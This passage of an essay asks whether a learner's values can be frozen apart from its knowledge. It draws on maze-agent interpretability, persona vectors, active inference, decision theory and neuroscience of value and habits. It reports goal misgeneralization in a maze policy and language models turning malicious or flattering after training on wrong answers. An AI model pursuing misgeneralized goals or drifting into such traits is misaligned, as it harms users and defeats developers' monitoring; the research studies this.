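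These edits may have changed what the network represents about the maze without changing its goals. In the formula $V = w \cdot \phi$, changing the cheese's apparent location changes the features $\phi$ and not the weights $w$, like the news about the baker. The cheese vector also fits this reading, since subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

A shard theorist could reply that a goal in such a network is just the circuit that draws it towards whatever location these channels mark, so the channels are part of the goal. This is a reasonable description of a simple network, but it isn't enough for someone designing a more capable planner. Such a planner could respond to a false belief in many ways, and the designer might not be able to predict which. To keep the planner's values fixed, the designer would need to find what makes it seek the cheese once it knows where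 the cheese is.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer correspond to moving up, right, down or left. When the cheese was outside the region used in training, these channels often pointed toward the top-right corner instead of the cheese. So the middle of the network can represent where the cheese is while a later layer directs the agent elsewhere. This suggests that representing the cheese's location and pursuing it are at least partly separate, although the study doesn't show that either could stay fixed while the other kept learning.

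### Several goals in the same channels

A network with several targets was organized differently. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network trained on a game called Heist. The player must collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. Even in mazes without locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, the trained network went for the blue key first about 93% of the time.

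The researchers put each of the four items in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze and compared the network's activity. They found that the same channels responded to every item, with no separate channel for the blue key or the gem. The channels' activity rose and fell in nearly the same pattern for each item, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the two layers they compared, but the overall level of activity differed.

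They could therefore redirect the network by adding the same number to every value in a layer. In a maze with an item in each of four arms, adding 4.8 made it collect the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52% of the time. According to the summary, strongly negative values mark the places that the network still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the items. Adding a constant makes the activity look like a later stage of the game, when the blue key would already be gone. The author is unsure why subtracting a constant leads to the red key.

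The researchers also set the activity in three arms of the maze to zero, which removed the marks that made those arms worth visiting. The network then went to the remaining arm every time. Zero is within the normal range of activity, so this result is better evidence of how the network works than the results from large offsets.

The current target and the map of places to visit are partly separate in code, in the sense used earlier. A simple readout of one layer's activity could identify the current target with 99.3% accuracy. But the same channels carry both the target and the map, so a programmer could not freeze the choice of target by freezing a few channels and letting the rest learn. The researchers found the same sharing when they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool built to split activity into more specialized features.

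Most of the results come from a single point in training. The general pattern also appeared at other points, but the roles of individual channels drifted during training. In a machine that kept learning, an edit to one channel could therefore stop working even if nobody had tried to change the machine's goals.

### Character traits in language models

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found comparable directions in the activity of language models, corresponding to traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. They prompted a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and took the difference between its average activity in the two cases. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it wrote made the trait stronger. When further training changed a model's character, its activity also tended to shift along the matching direction, so developers could monitor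 these directions for unwanted changes.

The study also gives some support to the single-structure view. Training a model on wrong answers, including to mathematics problems, could shift its character as well as its answers. If facts and traits had been stored in separate weights with separate teaching signals, training on wrong mathematics answers should not have made a model more malicious.

In a related argument, one reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* said he thought Anthropic's Claude Opus could already reason well about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. He thought its intuitions came from an inscrutable mixture of training text, generalization from what people say about morality, and later training on Anthropic's written principles for the model. On this account, a language model learns much of its sense of good and bad in the same way it learns geography.

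A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and it learns most of its concepts from text in which people have already judged things good or bad. A brain-like learner would keep changing its weights, form its concepts from its own experience and, if Byrnes is right, have a critic by design. The work on language models shows that researchers can find something like a character trait inside one learned structure, but it gives little reason to expect the trait to stay the same in a learner whose weights keep changing.

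### Wanting as a kind of expecting

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with others, starts from the idea that brains reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. A brain can do this by revising its expectations or by acting to make what it senses match them. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can conclude that the room is cold or put on a coat.

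The everyday explanation of behavior treats beliefs and desires as separate. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) gives the example of a rat that pulls a lever because it believes food will follow and because it wants food. Its beliefs are about which states of the world are most probable, and its desires are about which are most valuable. Some supporters of active inference think one kind of representation is enough, because they see a goal as just a belief about the outcome that the agent's actions will bring about. Yon and colleagues object that the theory then leaves important parts of thought and behavior unexplained.

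*A formal model of interpersonal inference* shows how to write preferences as expectations. Each final state $s_T$ has a return $r(s_T)$, and a function called the softmax turns the returns into probabilities:

$$P(s_T \mid m) = \frac{e^{\beta r(s_T)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta r(s')}}$$

Here $m$ is the agent, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the probabilities favor the better outcomes. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the returns are 2 for a warm roll, 1 for a stale roll and 0 for no roll. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The agent plans as if it were confident of getting the warm roll, so it chooses actions that make a warm roll likely. The probabilities keep all the information about its preferences, because the differences between their logarithms equal the differences between the returns.

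An active-inference agent chooses the plan $\pi$ with the lowest *expected free energy*. In a common form this is

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln Q(s \mid o, \pi) - \ln Q(s \mid \pi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln P(o \mid C)\big]$$

$Q$ is the agent's prediction of hidden states $s$ and observed outcomes $o$ if it follows the plan. The first average is the *epistemic value*, the amount the agent expects to learn. *Deep Active Inference and Scene Construction* links this term to curiosity because it favors actions that reveal something hidden. The second average is the preference term, which *Meta-control of the exploration-exploitation dilemma emerges from probabilistic inference over a hierarchy of time scales* calls instrumental value. $P(o \mid C)$ is the probability that the agent's preferences $C$ give to each outcome.

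The preference term can be worked out for the woman and her bakery. Suppose her preferences give a probability of 0.9 to having a roll and 0.1 to having none. She thinks that walking to the bakery gives her an 80% chance of a roll and that staying at home gives her 10%, since a friend might bring one. Leaving aside what she might learn on the way, the preference term for walking is

$$0.8\ln 0.9 + 0.2\ln 0.1 \approx -0.54$$

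It is about −2.08 for staying at home. $G$ subtracts this term, so walking has the lower expected free energy and she sets out. If she then hears that the baker has retired, she might put the chance of finding a roll there at 5%. The term for walking drops to about −2.19, and she stays at home. The change in her knowledge has changed her behavior, but the preferred probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1.

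Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer reply along these lines in *Active Inference Models Do Not Contradict Folk Psychology* (2022). Working models store the agent's preferences in one array and its knowledge of how the world works in others. A programmer could freeze the preference array and let the others learn. These models represent both wanting and expecting as probabilities, but the program uses them differently.

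The difference matters most when things go badly. Suppose the program learned preferences the same way it learned facts, by counting outcomes. The woman might start with a count of 9 for having a roll and 1 for having none, giving preferred probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After twenty mornings without a roll, the counts would be 9 and 21, and the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. She would now prefer having no roll because she usually had none. An agent that learned its preferences about hunger this way could starve without trying to find food, so at least some of its preferences must not be learned by counting outcomes.

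The active inference paper *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* suggests that in living things, goals tied to circumstances can change, whereas preferences linked to survival, such as being full and not starving, are probably hardwired. Like Byrnes's boundary between innate and learned, this distinction leaves open whether learned goals are separate from knowledge. Learned goals are the ones a designer would most want to keep fixed.

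In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) resists the reply by arguing that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. He defines desire as an inference with several levels. It begins with a general estimate of how the agent's feelings are changing, which he calls affective charge, and ends with an estimate of how much confidence to place in particular plans in the current situation. If this is how desire works in people, freezing one list of preferred outcomes would not fix what they want, because their desires would also depend on estimates they keep revising. The fact that a computer model can store preferences in a separate array doesn't show that he is wrong about the brain.

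### What preferences alone can reveal

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory in which an agent ranks propositions, such as "the bakery is open", by how much it would welcome learning that they are true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which combinations of probabilities and utilities fit such a ranking. Utility here means how good it would be for a proposition to be true, averaged over the ways in which it could be true. If $X$ and $Y$ can't both be true, then

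$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

The Jeffrey–Bolker result is that more than one combination usually fits. Let $A$ be "the bakery is open". One agent gives $A$ and not-$A$ a probability of 0.5 each, with utilities of 1 and −1. Another gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with utilities of about 0.83 and −1.25. For both agents, the average utility of whatever happens is zero:

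$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0 \qquad 0.6 \times 0.83 + 0.4 \times (-1.25) \approx 0$$

Both rank an open bakery first, no news second and a closed bakery last. Many other numbers would produce the same order for only three items, but these two agents can agree about every other proposition too. The second agent's numbers come from the first agent's by a general rule:

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\big(1 + 0.2\,U(X)\big) \qquad U'(X) = \frac{U(X)}{1 + 0.2\,U(X)}$$

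For $A$, the rule gives a probability of $0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.6$ and a utility of $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. The rule also works for more detailed propositions. Suppose the first agent gives "the bakery is open and the rolls are warm" a probability of 0.25 and a utility of 2. The second agent gives it a probability of 0.35 and a utility of about 1.43. The product of probability and utility is still 0.5, so the averages still hold. And since $U'$ always rises when $U$ rises, the ranking of propositions stays the same.

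With the factor 0.2, the rule works only if every utility is above −5, because otherwise some probabilities would be zero or negative. If utilities had neither an upper nor a lower bound, only a factor of zero would work, so the preferences would fix the probabilities. Leonard Savage's earlier theory gets a single set of probabilities by assuming instead that a prize is worth the same to the agent whatever else is true.

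Watching the two agents learn would not help an observer find out which one thought the bakery was more likely to be open, either. If both learn the same fact and update their probabilities in the standard way, their new preferences depend on how they already ranked propositions that include the fact. They ranked those identically, so their new preferences will also be identical, however many facts they learn this way.

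This limits what preferences can reveal about a mechanism, but the mechanism can still store probabilities and utilities separately. One machine could store probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 in one array and utilities of 1 and −1 in another, while a second machine stored the other set of numbers. Their choices would match, but a programmer could read the arrays and freeze the utilities in either machine. A machine that stored only the products of probability and utility, which are 0.5 and −0.5 in both cases, could still tell good news from bad, but it would have no separate utilities to freeze. A programmer could find this out only by examining its mechanism.

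## The view that the brain stores ways of acting and not values

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue that the brain makes many choices without working out what the options are worth, and that it may learn directly how to act. Many other neuroscientists think they have found stored values in the orbitofrontal cortex. If Hayden and Niv are right, a machine built like a brain might have few stored values to freeze.

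Hayden and Niv define value narrowly, as a single number for the worth of any good, on one scale that covers oranges, free time and money. The number belongs to the good itself, so it should stay the same whatever else is on offer. In the temporal-difference formula, this is closer to the reward $r$ than to the critic's forecast $V$. A brain without such a scale could still have some kind of critic, although a critic that adds up different kinds of reward needs some way to combine them. When a laboratory animal makes one choice and gets one drink, the forecast and the worth of the drink are the same, so recordings from these tasks are relevant to both.

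They also accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to, but they doubt that it usually does.

### Choosing without a scale of worth

Economists often claim only that people choose as if they were maximizing some quantity. Milton Friedman compared such people to a skilled billiards player, whose shots fit the geometry even though he doesn't calculate it. Hayden and Niv think neuroscientists have taken this description too literally, because several simple rules can produce choices without computing value.

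One such rule is to compare two flats on each feature and take the one that wins on more of them. Suppose three flats rank as follows:

| | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | best | worst | middle |
| Flat B | middle | best | worst |
| Flat C | worst | middle | best |

Flat A beats B on price and location, B beats C on price and size, and C beats A on size and location. Someone who always picks the flat that wins on more features will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. No fixed values could produce these choices, because A's value would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. People sometimes choose in circles like this. In laboratory studies where they choose which information to uncover, they also tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, instead of adding up everything about one option first.

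Bees choose a new home in a similarly piecemeal way. Sites differ in about twenty features, such as size and exposure to wind, but each scout checks only three or four of these features, and not very accurately. Scouts that like a site recruit others, and the swarm moves to the site that attracts followers fastest. The scouts' signals correlate with the quality of the site, although no bee has calculated that quality.

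These examples show that an animal can choose without a scale of worth, but brains may still have one. Rules that compare feature by feature work best when the options share features. A person can compare two flats by price, but it's harder to find a feature for comparing apple flavor with orange flavor, other than how much the person likes each one.

### Four levers and an actor

Hayden and Niv propose that the brain often learns a policy directly. Their main example is an actor–critic learner whose critic predicts reward for the situation as a whole, not for each action. A positive prediction error strengthens the preceding action, and a negative one weakens it.

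They imagine four actions that give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Say each action is pulling a different lever. While the actor pulls all four equally often, the critic's forecast settles near the average of 2.25 drops. The errors are then −1.25 and −0.25 for the two worse levers and 0.75 for each of the two better ones. As the actor shifts to the better levers, the forecast rises towards 3. Which of those two the actor comes to prefer depends on chance, because the one it happens to pull more often gets strengthened more often.

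At the end of training, the actor's weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. Nobody could work out the payments from these numbers. The fourth lever pays as much as the third, but it has the same weight as the lever that pays one drop. Levers that paid 0, 0, 50 and 49 could have produced the same weights. The weights partway through training, which Hayden and Niv illustrate with 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, aren't a reliable guide either. The critic can't supply the missing information, since it has learned only that the situation is worth about 3 drops.

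As in the maze-solving network, the critic helps only with training, not with making choices. Freezing it would leave the trained actor's choices unchanged, whereas freezing the critic in Byrnes's model would hold constant something that current choices depend on.

Hayden and Niv cite two experiments in which people seemed to learn policies. In one, by Li and Daw in 2011, people chose between two options and then saw the payoffs of both. Their choices, and prediction-error signals in the basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum), suggested that they raised their opinion of one option while lowering that of the other. In a learner that kept a separate estimate for each option, changing one estimate would not require changing the other.

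In the other, Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had people learn which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of another two brought punishments less often. They then offered new pairs. When the worse rewarding option was paired with the better punishing one, people tended to choose the punishing one. In made-up numbers, this is like preferring an option that loses a dollar a quarter of the time to one that wins a dollar a quarter of the time. This makes sense if people had learned "pick this one" about the punishing option and "avoid this one" about the rewarding option.

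Hayden and Niv say that value learning can't explain this result. That is true if the values are absolute, but people might instead store each option's worth relative to the average of its original pair. If the pairs averaged a 50-cent win and a 50-cent loss, the winning option would be 25 cents below its pair's average and the losing option 25 cents above its own. A learner that stored these relative values would make the same mistake, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a single scale of worth than against stored values in general.

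### What the cells in the orbitofrontal cortex track

The strongest evidence for stored values comes from monkeys choosing between juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, offered monkeys different amounts of two juices and inferred the juices' relative worth from the choices. In one example, a drop of the preferred juice was worth 4.1 drops of the other. They recorded from 931 cells, and the activity of 505 (54%) varied with the amounts on offer. The activity of fewer than 5% depended on where the juices appeared on the screen or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose.

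*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three kinds of cell from this experiment. *Offer value* cells track the value of one of the juices, *chosen value* cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey picks, and *taste* cells mark which juice it picked. These variables explained the recordings better than many others the researchers tried, including the sum of the two values and the difference between them.

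*Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2014) reports later recordings from the same site, where many cells again distinguished between juices, 65% in one animal and 54% in the other. Rats seem to differ. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that separate groups of cells in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex respond to the amount of food and to the delay before it comes, and that cells there do respond to location. A single scale would combine amount and delay, so the rat's cells don't appear to use one.

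The monkey results make it unlikely that the cells simply represent an eye movement. Other explanations are harder to exclude, because a juice that a monkey values more also gets more of its attention and makes it respond more vigorously. Hayden and Niv add that some cells in the area fire more for better options, others fire less, and most show no relation to value at all. They suggest that the cells may represent which option is present. If cells responded to three options in a random order of strength, one in six would appear to fire more as value rose and one in six would appear to fire less, so a third would look like value cells. This worry is more serious for experiments with three options than for Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's, which also varied the amounts of juice.

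The two sides also disagree about whether the cells track absolute or relative worth. In 1999 Tremblay and Schultz found cells that responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that the cells represent a preference, which the brain can have only after comparing the options. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues likewise found that when monkeys saw two options one after the other, many cells tracked the difference in value once the second appeared (*Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, 2019).

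Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had already offered another explanation for the 1999 result, that cells adjust their sensitivity to the range of values on offer. Suppose a cell can fire up to 20 times a second. If the monkey is offered up to 2 drops, each drop adds 10 spikes a second. If it is offered up to 10 drops, each drop adds only 2 spikes a second. A rate of 10 spikes a second would then mean 1 drop in the first case and 5 in the second, although the cell is tracking an amount in both.

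Two findings support this explanation. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, showed that a cell's response to one juice didn't depend on which other juice was available. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of offers changes the cells' sensitivity (range adaptation) but not the monkeys' preferences, so some later stage of the decision must correct for the change. Hayden and Niv know about range adaptation but think a preference signal is the simpler explanation. The 2007 result is hard to reconcile with their view, because a preference between two juices should depend on both juices.

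Electrical stimulation has since shown that activity in this area affects what monkeys choose. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, linked choices to the activity of offer value cells. A later experiment, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison between juices without altering the value of either offer. This suggests that the monkey brain does have an estimate of each offer that is separate from the comparison. But *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* lists studies that found these signals in many regions. Silencing also doesn't always disrupt choice, as *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports for rodents.

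Even if these are value cells, freezing their connections might be awkward. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, found that cells become tied to different goods when the context changes. A cell that tracks the value of apple juice in one set of choices can track the value of another juice in the next, so freezing its connections would not be the same as freezing the liking for apple juice.

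### The test that Hayden and Niv ask for

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, based on the idea that values on a common scale should add up. A monkey would learn that two pictures each predict 0.1 ml of juice and that a third predicts 0.2 ml. The experimenters would then show the first two pictures together for the first time. If the cells track value, their response to the pair should resemble their response to the third picture. There is no reason to expect this if the cells encode the identity of each picture, because the pair and the third picture look nothing alike.

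The monkey might like the pair and the single picture equally, so cells that represent preference could pass the test too. For this reason, Hayden and Niv would also like to see the response stay the same when experimenters change the monkey's preference without changing the juice, for instance by showing one picture more often. They note that in research so far, activity in areas associated with value does change when preferences change in this way.

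They wrote in 2021 that they knew of nobody who had carried out the additivity test, and nobody appears to have published that exact experiment since. The closest work comes from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, where monkeys choose between bundles that combine two rewards in different amounts. According to the laboratory's summary, *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a cell can respond similarly to two bundles that the monkey likes equally, even though they contain different amounts of juice. It responds more strongly to a bundle the monkey prefers, even if that bundle has less of one juice.

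These cells combine two rewards into one signal, which counts against the idea that they only represent identity. But the bundles match in how much the monkey prefers them, so the result doesn't separate value from preference.

### Habits

The dispute about juice concerns deliberate choices. Habits are better evidence for the view that the brain stores ways of acting, because an animal can carry out a habit even when it no longer wants the result.

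Psychologists test for this with *outcome devaluation*. They train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat until it is full. Then they give the rat the lever again, usually without delivering food, so that it can't learn anything new from the results. If the rat presses less, it is taking the food's current value into account. If it presses as much as before, psychologists classify the pressing as a habit. The inference isn't certain, because a rat might also keep pressing if it treated the test as a new situation in which the food was good again.

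One explanation of habits is that the brain stores, or *caches*, a value for the action itself. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* attributes this explanation to reinforcement learning. The woman on her way to work might have a stored value of 9 for turning left at the corner. If she stops liking bread overnight, the value stays at 9 until a few disappointing trips lower it, so she keeps turning left in the meantime. On this account, her habit still depends on a stored value, even though that value is out of date.

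Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, offer a different explanation, in which repetition alone strengthens an action. In its simplest form, the strength $H$ of each action $a$ in a given situation changes as follows:

$$H_{\text{new}}(a) = H(a) + \alpha\,\big(c(a) - H(a)\big)$$

Here $c(a)$ is 1 if the animal has just taken action $a$ and 0 if it took another one, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the woman turns left every morning, the strength of turning left rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first morning, 0.19 after the second, and about 0.88 after the twentieth. Reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the strength would rise just as fast if the bakery sold her nothing.

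Before an action can become a habit, something else has to make the learner choose it. In the model that Miller, Ludvig and colleagues present in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, a goal-directed system uses values to choose actions, and a habit system copies whatever the learner does often. They simulate a learner that gets a reward half the time for action A and never for action B. After 1,000 trials, the reward rates swap. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is now better, but the habit system keeps favoring A until the learner has chosen B consistently for some time.

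Miller and colleagues show that their model reproduces the main findings about habits, including insensitivity to devaluation and the tendency of people and animals to repeat earlier choices whatever the result. The model also fits evidence about the brain that would be odd if habits were cached values. Cached and planned values seem to depend on largely the same regions, mostly those that support goal-directed behavior, while habits depend on others.

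The evidence from people is mixed. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and this kind of habit had little relation to measures based on value. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also found that repeating actions reduced the influence of goals on what people did next. However, *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that extra practice didn't make people less sensitive to devaluation, although it has done so in many but not all animal studies. The practice did make their responses feel more automatic. A stronger effect might require weeks or months of practice.

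### What this means for freezing

If a machine had habits of the kind Miller and colleagues describe, those habits would keep changing after its critic was frozen. Anything it did often, even by mistake, would become easier to do again. Even if its values were exactly those its makers had approved, a devaluation test could still show it acting against them.

If the actor still learns from reward, freezing only the critic could also make some of the machine's tendencies more extreme. Suppose a frozen critic forecasts a reward of 5 in a situation where one action has started to yield 8. A critic that was still learning would raise its forecast until the error of 3 disappeared. With a frozen critic, the error stays at 3 every time, so the actor keeps strengthening the action.

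A designer could freeze the actor and the habits as well, but the machine would then stop learning useful routines and would have to plan tasks that a person does without thinking. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, it would have to consider 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences. A good critic shortens the work by estimating how promising the situation is after, say, three steps, which leaves only 64 sequences. But a frozen critic's estimates may be useless in situations that were unfamiliar when it was frozen.

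How much ability the machine loses when its designer freezes its values depends on which account of habits is right. If habits are cached values, stopping all value updates also stops new habits from forming, so the designer gains control over the machine's behavior but the machine loses some skill. If habits need only repetition, the machine can keep acquiring routines with its values frozen, but the designer has less control over what it does.

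To address the loss of ability, Byrnes proposes relying on planning and keeping any new desires weak. In a footnote to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he compares habits to a cache of things the machine could also work out by planning, so the loss of ability depends on how much of the work the machine does by planning. He concludes that machines could still be very powerful if their desire updates were restricted, but he doesn't estimate how much slower or less capable they would be.

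Keeping new desires weak makes most sense if habits are cached values, because a programmer can limit those values. The limit would have to apply to the combined strength of the new desires, since 25 of them with a strength of 5 could together outweigh an important desire with a strength of 100. But if a habit comes from repetition, there is no desire behind it to weaken. The programmer would instead have to limit how much habits affect the machine's decisions, perhaps by excluding them from decisions where a mistake would be serious. The machine would then have to plan those decisions every time.

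## The view that value is computed from knowledge when needed

On the fourth view, the brain keeps a map of what leads to what, uses it to predict a plan's outcome, and judges that outcome by its present needs. It stores no estimate of how good the plan is. If this is right, a designer could freeze only the rule for judging outcomes, not value itself, because the machine would work out value afresh each time.

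### Rats and Dead Sea salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, taught 12 rats to dislike a metal lever. The lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then put water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth, whatever the rat did. A second lever came before sugar water and a third before nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

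One night, after at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no more interest than before in the other two levers, so the drugs had not simply made them more active.

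Later that day the rats tasted the salt water again, and they showed signs of pleasure, such as sticking out their tongues, about 40 times as often as before. After the rats had free access to salt for several days, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the very salty water since the day of the test.

A value stored for the lever can't explain this. Suppose the critic had stored −10 for the lever, and the shortage made salt water worth +10. If each update corrects half the error, the stored value would rise to 0 after the lever and salt water next occurred together, then to 5 and 7.5 after the next two pairings. When the lever first appeared on the test day, its value would still have been −10, so the rats should have kept away from it.

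Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats' brains combined a memory of the salty taste with their current need for salt. They describe this with a formula that is, in outline,

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is what the animal has learned about the cue, and $\kappa$ is the present state of its body and brain. In the state in which the animal learned, $\kappa$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. Suppose $r_t$ is −2, no later reward is expected, and the shortage raises $\kappa$ to 150. The logarithm is then about 5, and adding it to −2 gives the lever a value of about 3. Multiplying −2 by a positive number would have left the value negative.

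The formula doesn't explain why only the salt lever became attractive, since adding 5 to the value of the third lever would have made that lever attractive too. Something has to match the shortage to the remembered taste of salt.

### Byrnes's reading

Byrnes can explain the result without giving up the idea that value is stored. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he suggests that the rats' critic still gave the salt lever a bad score, while another thought assessor predicted the taste of salt. On his account, that prediction was the same before and after the injection, but the innate circuits responded to it differently afterwards and overrode the critic because the body was short of salt.

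Other recordings show that the brain's reaction to salt depends on the body's needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats in their normal state tasted salt, dopamine neurons in their midbrain became less active than usual. When the rats were short of sodium, salt made these neurons fire more than sugar had. These responses were to the taste itself and not to a cue, so they support only part of Byrnes's explanation.

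Rats don't always adjust so quickly. In an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty favored the lever. Robinson and Berridge cite similar failures in which rats newly short of sodium did not work for salt until they had tasted it in that state.

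Byrnes thinks timing may explain the difference. The salt water arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to a feeder and open a flap. He proposes that predictions of tastes and other bodily reactions fade within seconds, while the critic's forecast extends much further ahead. In one of Balleine's studies, rats that had learned to press a lever when hungry kept pressing it when full, but they seldom opened the flap to get the food. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he set out to find more watermelon and felt ill only when he got close to the stalls.

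Byrnes offers another explanation of the salt experiment. Earlier in their lives, the rats may sometimes have run slightly short of salt, and their ordinary feed may have tasted a little salty. Their critics could then have learned a general rule that salt is good when the body lacks it. Byrnes doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but he thinks it is worth checking. If it is right, a stored critic could have produced the sudden change, because the body's state would be one of its inputs. The experiment rules out a fixed number attached to the lever, but not every kind of learned value function.

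Which explanation is right matters to a designer who wants to freeze a machine's values. If the machine's state is an input to its critic, freezing the critic's weights would also preserve the way the machine's wants change with its state. If innate circuits cause those changes, as Byrnes thinks, the designer has to check those circuits too, since they could reverse a want that she had frozen.

### A table of what follows what

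A planner that works out every step in advance can respond to any change it knows about, but the work takes time. Peter Dayan described a cheaper method in 1993. The learner stores a table, called the *successor representation*, of how often it expects to visit each situation after starting from each other one. It keeps the rewards in a separate list. To find the value of a situation, it multiplies the expected visits by the rewards and adds up the results:

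$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,r(s') \qquad \text{or} \qquad V = M \cdot r$$

$M(s,s')$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$ after starting in $s$, with later visits counting for less if there is a discount. *Reward Bases* derives the formula by writing value as the reward now, plus the discounted reward one step later, two steps later and so on:

$$V = r + \gamma T r + \gamma^2 T^2 r + \dots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots)\,r$$

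$T$ gives the probability of moving from each situation to every other in a single step, and $I$ stands for the situation the learner is already in. The expression in brackets is $M$.

Suppose a building has four rooms. Room A leads to room C, which has a reward of 10, and room B leads to room D, which has a reward of 1. There is no discount, and A and B have no rewards of their own. The table is then:

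| Starting room | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the first two rows by the rewards gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 1. If the learner finds that the reward in D has gone up to 20, it changes one number in the list of rewards, and the value of B becomes 20 without another walk from B to D. A learner that had stored the value of B directly would have to make that walk several times.

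Suppose a builder moves a door so that A leads to D. The true value of A is now 20, but the table still predicts a visit to C, so the learner goes on valuing A at 10. The learner can correct the table by comparing the predicted visits with where it actually went, much as a critic learns from reward. If each entry moves by half its error, then after one walk from A to D the table predicts half a visit to C and half a visit to D, and the learner values A at 15. After another walk, it values A at 17.5. A planner whose model included the new door would have computed 20 without taking a step.

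*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes what this method predicts in the devaluation test used to study habits. A learner with a successor representation should stop working for unwanted food at once, as a planner would, if it knows the sequence of steps well. It should not stop at once if the sequence has recently changed.

### A test in people

*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that people, too, have trouble when routes change. The evidence comes from two experiments that Momennejad and colleagues published in 2017.

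In the first, 58 people played 20 short games. In each game they watched two sequences of three pictures and learned which sequence ended in the larger reward. They then saw only the second and third pictures of each sequence. In eight of the games the experimenters had swapped the final rewards, in another eight the links between the second and third pictures, and in four they had changed nothing. At the end they asked the players to rate which of the two first pictures they preferred. The players had not seen those pictures since the change, so they had to work out its effect.

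Swapping either the rewards or the links should have reversed people's preference. Their ratings shifted more when the rewards were swapped than when the links were, and a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. They also took longer to answer after the links were swapped. But their ratings shifted much more after either swap than in games where nothing changed.

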